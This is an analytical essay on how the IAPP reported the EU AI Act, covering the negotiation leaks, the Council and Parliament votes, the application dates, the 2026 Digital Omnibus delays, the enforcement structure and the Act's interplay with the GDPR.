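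These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine providers only from 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Digital Omnibus left the threshold at 10^25 but strengthened the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. According to the European Parliament's summary, the office now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group.

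The AI Office sent providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an IAPP analysis by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026) also describes, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up such requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. Its signatories objected that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

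Most privacy professionals work for companies that use these models rather than build them. For them, the useful part of the chapter is the requirement that model providers give documentation to companies building on their models. The AI Office has opened a channel for those companies to report providers that break the rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

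### Where the IAPP got its information

The mid-November story contains the IAPP's best original reporting on the crisis. Zenner and Tudorache spoke to the IAPP directly, and Tudorache and Brando Benifei also spoke on stage at its congress. The story credits Euractiv with the news that Spain was mediating. It names no source for the demand by France and Germany or the early end to the meeting, and qualifies both with "reportedly", although Zenner's remark about leaving the room partly confirms that the meeting ended early.

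The December story contains almost no first-hand reporting on the talks. The anonymous participant's account and the document on general-purpose AI came from Reuters, and the account of which subjects were progressing and which were stalled came from Euractiv. Breton's announcement was a public post. The IAPP attributes most of this material, so a careful reader could tell that its reporters had not spoken to anyone in the room that night. Its short news items of 25 October and 27 November relay Euractiv's reporting.

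Reliance on Euractiv was common. DLA Piper's article on the negotiations has 14 footnotes, of which 12 cite Euractiv and two cite Reuters. The IAPP also drew heavily on Euractiv, so the match between the two accounts is only weak confirmation of either.

Luca Bertuzzi wrote much of Euractiv's coverage. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor who also interviewed him after the deal, introduced him as "widely regarded as the leading source" on the negotiations. Few specialist publications could keep a reporter on the talks full-time, so the IAPP had good reason to follow someone who covered them closely. But repeating stories based on leaks was risky. People who leak drafts often want to influence the negotiation, and a publication that repeats the story can't judge their motives as well as the journalist who knows who they are.

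Three days after the agreement, The Privacy Advisor Podcast (2023) released Bracy's interview with Bertuzzi about the negotiations and what would come next. The introduction calls Bertuzzi "a window into the process." The interview let listeners hear from the journalist behind much of what they had been reading, but it could not serve as an independent check on his reporting. Bertuzzi later wrote Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), published on the day the Commission's powers over model providers took effect.

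## From agreement to law, and what privacy professionals were told

In the week of the December deal, Roccia told IAPP members in *What's ahead for EU AI Act* that the law had never been closer to affecting their work. But compliance teams need clauses, definitions and dates, which readers first saw in a leak on Monday 22 January 2024.

### The leaked texts

Luca Bertuzzi published the first document, an 892-page table. It set the Commission's proposal and the positions of Parliament and the Council beside the agreed draft in a fourth column, so readers could see where each clause had come from. Bertuzzi called publishing it a "rather unprecedented decision" and justified it by the public attention to the law. Soon afterwards Laura Caroli, Brando Benifei's adviser, shared a 258-page consolidated version, which was more practical for a company that only wanted to know its duties.

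The leak mattered mainly because of its timing. Governments had received the text only on Sunday afternoon, according to Bertuzzi's reporting, which the IAPP relayed. A Council working party was due to discuss it on Wednesday, and the ambassadors were to vote on 2 February. Bertuzzi expected national delegates to have time to study only the key articles. The leak gave companies and campaigners the draft about a day after governments received it, with eleven days left to lobby those governments before the vote.

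France was still considering whether it could win concessions on foundation models by assembling a blocking minority. In the Council, at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law of this kind. France, Germany, Italy and Austria, which together have almost half the population, all reportedly had reservations. Without Germany, the other three would have fallen short of 35% even if Slovakia had joined them.

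IAPP staff searched the draft for what their members would need. Joe Jones, the research director, picked out the dates. Isabelle Roccia and Laura Pliauskaite looked for clauses on training and knowledge, and found three that concerned most organizations:

- people who develop, supply or use AI need enough "AI literacy" to comply with the law;
- whoever oversees a high-risk system needs the competence, training and authority to do so;
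- organizations that use high-risk systems must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep records.

The selection was sensible, but the IAPP took all three points from the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. The duties are in the articles, most of which the IAPP listed only by number. Under Article 26 of the final Act, for example, an employer that uses high-risk recruitment software must assign oversight to trained people and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Since those logs may contain applicants' personal data, the privacy team must also decide how long the GDPR allows the employer to keep them.

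### The votes

Germany gave way on Tuesday 30 January. Bracy and Caitlin Andrews reported in their IAPP story on the ambassadors' vote that the digital minister, Volker Wissing, had dropped his opposition after a compromise. According to Politico, Wissing's spokesman said Germany had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices.

Bracy and Andrews repeated this without comment, which could have misled readers who worked for medical device makers. The EU's medical device rules are on the Act's list of product safety laws, so AI in a medical device can be high-risk. The EU kept those rules on the list when it amended the Act in 2026.

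All 27 member states approved the text on 2 February, but Euractiv reported that three had reservations. France wanted assurance that the Act would not stifle its AI companies or overburden businesses. Slovakia asked for clearer definitions, international alignment and the possibility of national rules for AI in non-professional activities. Austria was concerned about data protection, the exceptions for law enforcement and remote biometric identification. Its objections resembled Parliament's original position. Readers of the IAPP's earlier coverage had little reason to expect this from a government, because that coverage had presented Parliament on one side and the governments on the other.

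The story's best original material was the comments sent to the IAPP by Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes. She was relieved by the vote but called it "just the beginning of a complex journey". The Act left many questions to standards, guidelines, codes of conduct and further legal acts. Bracy and Andrews told readers to expect at least 20 delegated acts, which the Commission uses to fill in or change details of a law. Kutterer's warning proved more useful to compliance teams than the news of unanimity, because the EU later had to move its own deadlines when the standards were delayed.

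According to the story, Parliament's final vote was expected in April, but it came on 13 March. Members approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Andrews, who covered the vote for the IAPP, described it as largely procedural. She also quoted Kai Zenner, who thought the list of high-risk uses was still vague and feared that complicated governance would put smaller companies off investing in AI. He preferred an imperfect law to none, but thought it would do more harm than good if it stayed unchanged for many years.

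The Council adopted the Act on 21 May, completing the legislative process. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU adopts AI Act* reported that governments now had to appoint authorities to enforce the law, and that data experts expected them to choose very different kinds of body.

### Working out the dates

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the twentieth day after its publication. The first rules applied from 2 February 2025, the day after the first six months ended. Counting 12, 24 and 36 months the same way gives 2 August in 2025, 2026 and 2027. The table compares the original calendar, from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, with the version now in force.

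| Months | Date | What was to start in the 2024 Act | Change made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 February 2025 | Bans and AI literacy | None; two new bans apply from 2 December 2026 |
| 12 | 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models, national authorities, most penalty rules | None to these dates |
| 24 | 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including high-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring | Listed uses moved to 2 December 2027 |
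| 36 | 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for regulated products such as lifts | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

In January 2024 the IAPP told readers that high-risk obligations would start after 36 months, and added that this long period seemed to have "flown under the radar". In the final Act, the 36 months applied only to Article 6(1), which covers AI in products regulated by EU safety law. Hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses fell under the general 24-month deadline. A bank that relied on the IAPP's report would have planned for August 2027, a year after the legal deadline for its credit-scoring system.

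The mistake is understandable, because the clause cites Article 6 instead of describing the systems, and a reader has to look it up to learn that a system can become high-risk in two ways. Andrews also wrote in the March report that the high-risk rules were three years away, so the bank would not have found a correction there.

The January report also linked the six-month date only to the bans. In the final Act, the AI literacy duty started on the same day and applied to every organization that provided or used AI professionally, whatever the risk tier. For most IAPP members, this duty was the Act's first new requirement.

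### The postponement of 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules. A parallel proposal would change the GDPR, so privacy professionals faced revisions of both laws at once. Bracy interviewed Caroli again in *Former AI Act negotiator Laura Caroli on the proposed EU Digital Omnibus*, introducing her as someone who could assess the changes and predict the negotiations. She was well qualified to explain what Parliament had intended in 2023, but she was hardly neutral, since the Commission wanted to delay rules she had helped write. The IAPP also published staff analyses of the package and listed them alongside the interview in *What the EU's proposed Digital Omnibus means for AI governance professionals*.

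Parliament and the Council agreed on the changes in May 2026. The resulting regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before the high-risk rules for listed uses would have started. Companies that had prepared for the original date had spent money earlier than necessary, but waiting had carried a considerable legal risk.

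The European Union said the delay was mainly because technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. Bracy's readers had heard about the problem with standards in November 2022, when Alberto Di Felice of DIGITALEUROPE said that companies would have two years to comply and that "there's going to be zero harmonized standards". Harmonized standards turn a general legal requirement into technical steps. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to meet the requirement. Without them, the provider has to work out for itself, for example, what level of accuracy is appropriate.

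Some high-risk systems can stay on the market after the new dates without complying. If a company first sells a recruitment tool in October 2027 and never significantly changes its design, it can keep selling that model after 2 December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Private employers can still buy and use the tool, though the GDPR applies to the applicants' data. The exemption ends if the company significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A privacy team that buys AI software will therefore need to ask when the supplier first sold that model and what has changed since.

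Two other amendments affect the advice that the IAPP gave in 2024. Organizations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure that it is sufficient, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Some form of training is still compulsory, but an employer that offers suitable courses is in a stronger legal position than before if an employee learns little from them.

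The other amendment concerns sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and explain in their GDPR records why they needed it. An employer could use sensitive data to test whether its recruitment software rejects disabled applicants more often, and its data protection officer would do much of the work.

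### Who enforces the Act

The negotiators also argued over enforcement, and the GDPR served as a warning. Under its one-stop-shop, a company active in several EU countries deals mainly with the data protection authority where it has its main establishment, which leads the case and cooperates with the others. The company avoids parallel investigations, but a slow or understaffed lead authority can delay a case that affects people across Europe.

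Dragoș Tudorache told Bracy in 2022 that he had "peered over the fence" at data protection regulators and seen how short of resources they were. He wanted a strong EU board with its own secretariat. It would combine features of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators coordinate, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions. Benifei also expected a stronger body than the Commission had proposed, but doubted Parliament would support a full agency.

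A year later, in the middle of the foundation-model crisis, Tudorache called the enforcement talks "less heated", but he still insisted to the IAPP that national enforcement was not enough, particularly for large platforms. Benifei suggested leaving some details to the future AI Office. This would have helped the negotiators meet their deadline, but it would also have let officials settle questions that legislators had not. IAPP's *European Parliament tackles governance angle of proposed AI Act* (2023) describes a compromise in which the AI Office would oversee enforcement, national governments would carry out its tasks, and a board would keep the application of the law consistent.

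Under the final Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems, such as a small company's recruitment tool, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In 2026 the EU also made the AI Office responsible for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, including chatbots inside major social networks. This largely met Tudorache's demand on platforms, more than two years after he made it.

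Zhou (2025) blames the GDPR's dependence on national authorities for inconsistent application, inefficient enforcement and weak deterrence, and expects similar problems under the AI Act. Zhou thinks central supervision of general-purpose models may help, but it would not cover the recruitment tool. But participants at a conference covered by Privacy Laws & Business asked whether the Act made the Commission too powerful. Independent authorities enforce the GDPR, whereas the Commission is a political body that also proposes laws and promotes European industry.

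IAPP members could not assume that their data protection authority would also be their AI regulator. The Act gives that role to the European Data Protection Supervisor for the EU's own institutions. The supervisor himself, Wiewiórowski (2026), says in *IMCO-LIBE AI Act Working Group* that many early commentators took this as a hint to national governments to choose their data protection authorities too. But governments were free to decide, and a company may have to deal with one authority about a system's safety and another about the personal data it uses.

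### The GDPR as a guide

Bracy used the GDPR as a reference point from the start. In 2022 the podcast with Tudorache covered the overlap between the two laws and what it meant for privacy professionals, according to the introduction to IAPP's *The EU AI Act*. Tudorache said in the accompanying article that nobody was trying to "chip away at or add to the GDPR". He left open whether companies could process personal data more freely in a regulatory sandbox, where they test a system under an authority's supervision. Article 59 of the final Act allows some reuse of personal data in sandboxes for certain public-interest projects under strict conditions.

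After Parliament's vote in June 2023, the IAPP reported, Tudorache told reporters that the GDPR's drafters had "left companies to struggle with legal definitions" and that the AI Act would avoid this through technical standards. His criticism was fair, because the GDPR requires "appropriate" security measures, for instance, and leaves companies, regulators and courts to work out what that means. But a law that relies on standards is hard to follow until they exist. By February 2024 Zenner was predicting a period of legal uncertainty over definitions and the number of authorities (Hersey, 2024, *EU AI Act to lead to period of legal uncertainty*). Kaminski (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a softer body of technical standards, and sees this design as a threat to its legitimacy.

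The two laws also assign responsibility differently. The GDPR applies when an organization processes personal data, and it puts the main responsibility on whoever decides why and how to process it. The AI Act follows the EU's product safety laws, so its high-risk rules put most duties on the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. An employer that buys recruitment software is usually mainly responsible for applicants' data under the GDPR. Under the AI Act, the supplier must manage the system's risks, write the technical documentation and declare that the system conforms to the law, while the employer has fewer duties. A privacy professional who copied the GDPR's division of responsibility would take on some of the supplier's work and might not ask for the documents the supplier owes.

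Mondaq's *One compliance program for two frameworks* points out that this declaration has no equivalent in the GDPR. It also describes high-risk systems as needing "pre-market approval", which overstates the requirement. For most listed uses, the provider checks its own system without outside approval. Among the listed uses, the Act provides for an outside assessor only for biometric systems.

Bracy discussed the contrast between the AI Act and the GDPR with Caroli in a podcast of 1 May 2024. The IAPP announced that the episode would cover how the Act "fundamentally differs" from the GDPR and what rights it gives individuals. The GDPR gives people many rights against any organization that holds their data, including access, correction and erasure. The AI Act adds only a right to complain and a right to an explanation of certain decisions, because it protects people mainly through requirements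 on the AI system itself. The interview came out after Parliament's vote, when readers had already seen more than two years of coverage comparing the Act with the GDPR, which they knew.

The comparison with the GDPR is most useful for organizing the work. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the two laws share many principles, such as transparency and accountability. A company can add its AI systems to its existing inventory of data processing and build on its current impact assessments and supplier checks. But the existing inventory would miss AI systems that use no personal data, such as software that controls a lift's brakes. Supplier checks also have to become more frequent. In Bloomberg Government's *Europe's Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI*, Francesco Marzoni, who is responsible for data and analytics at Ikea's largest retailer, said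 managing third parties was harder than under the GDPR because AI models keep changing.

Politicians also hoped to repeat the GDPR's influence abroad. The "Brussels effect" occurs when companies apply EU rules worldwide because a single standard is cheaper, or when other governments copy them. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* notes that the GDPR's success led observers to expect the same of the AI Act. In June 2023, Tudorache said the effect "will not suffice" for AI and that democracies would have to work together. On the day of Parliament's final vote, Thierry Breton still declared Europe "a global standard-setter in AI". Kaminski doubts that the Act is suited to export. The Act's structure supports that doubt, because a country that copied the text would also need standards bodies, assessors and product safety laws like the EU's. A multinational's privacy team therefore had less reason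 than in 2018 to treat the European rules as a template for every market.

Even in the EU, companies in mid-2026 still lacked official advice on applying the GDPR and the AI Act together. The Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines, and an EDPB lawyer described their planned contents at the IAPP's Dublin conference that June. According to IAPP's *A sneak peek into upcoming guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay* (2026), the final version could follow by the end of the year.
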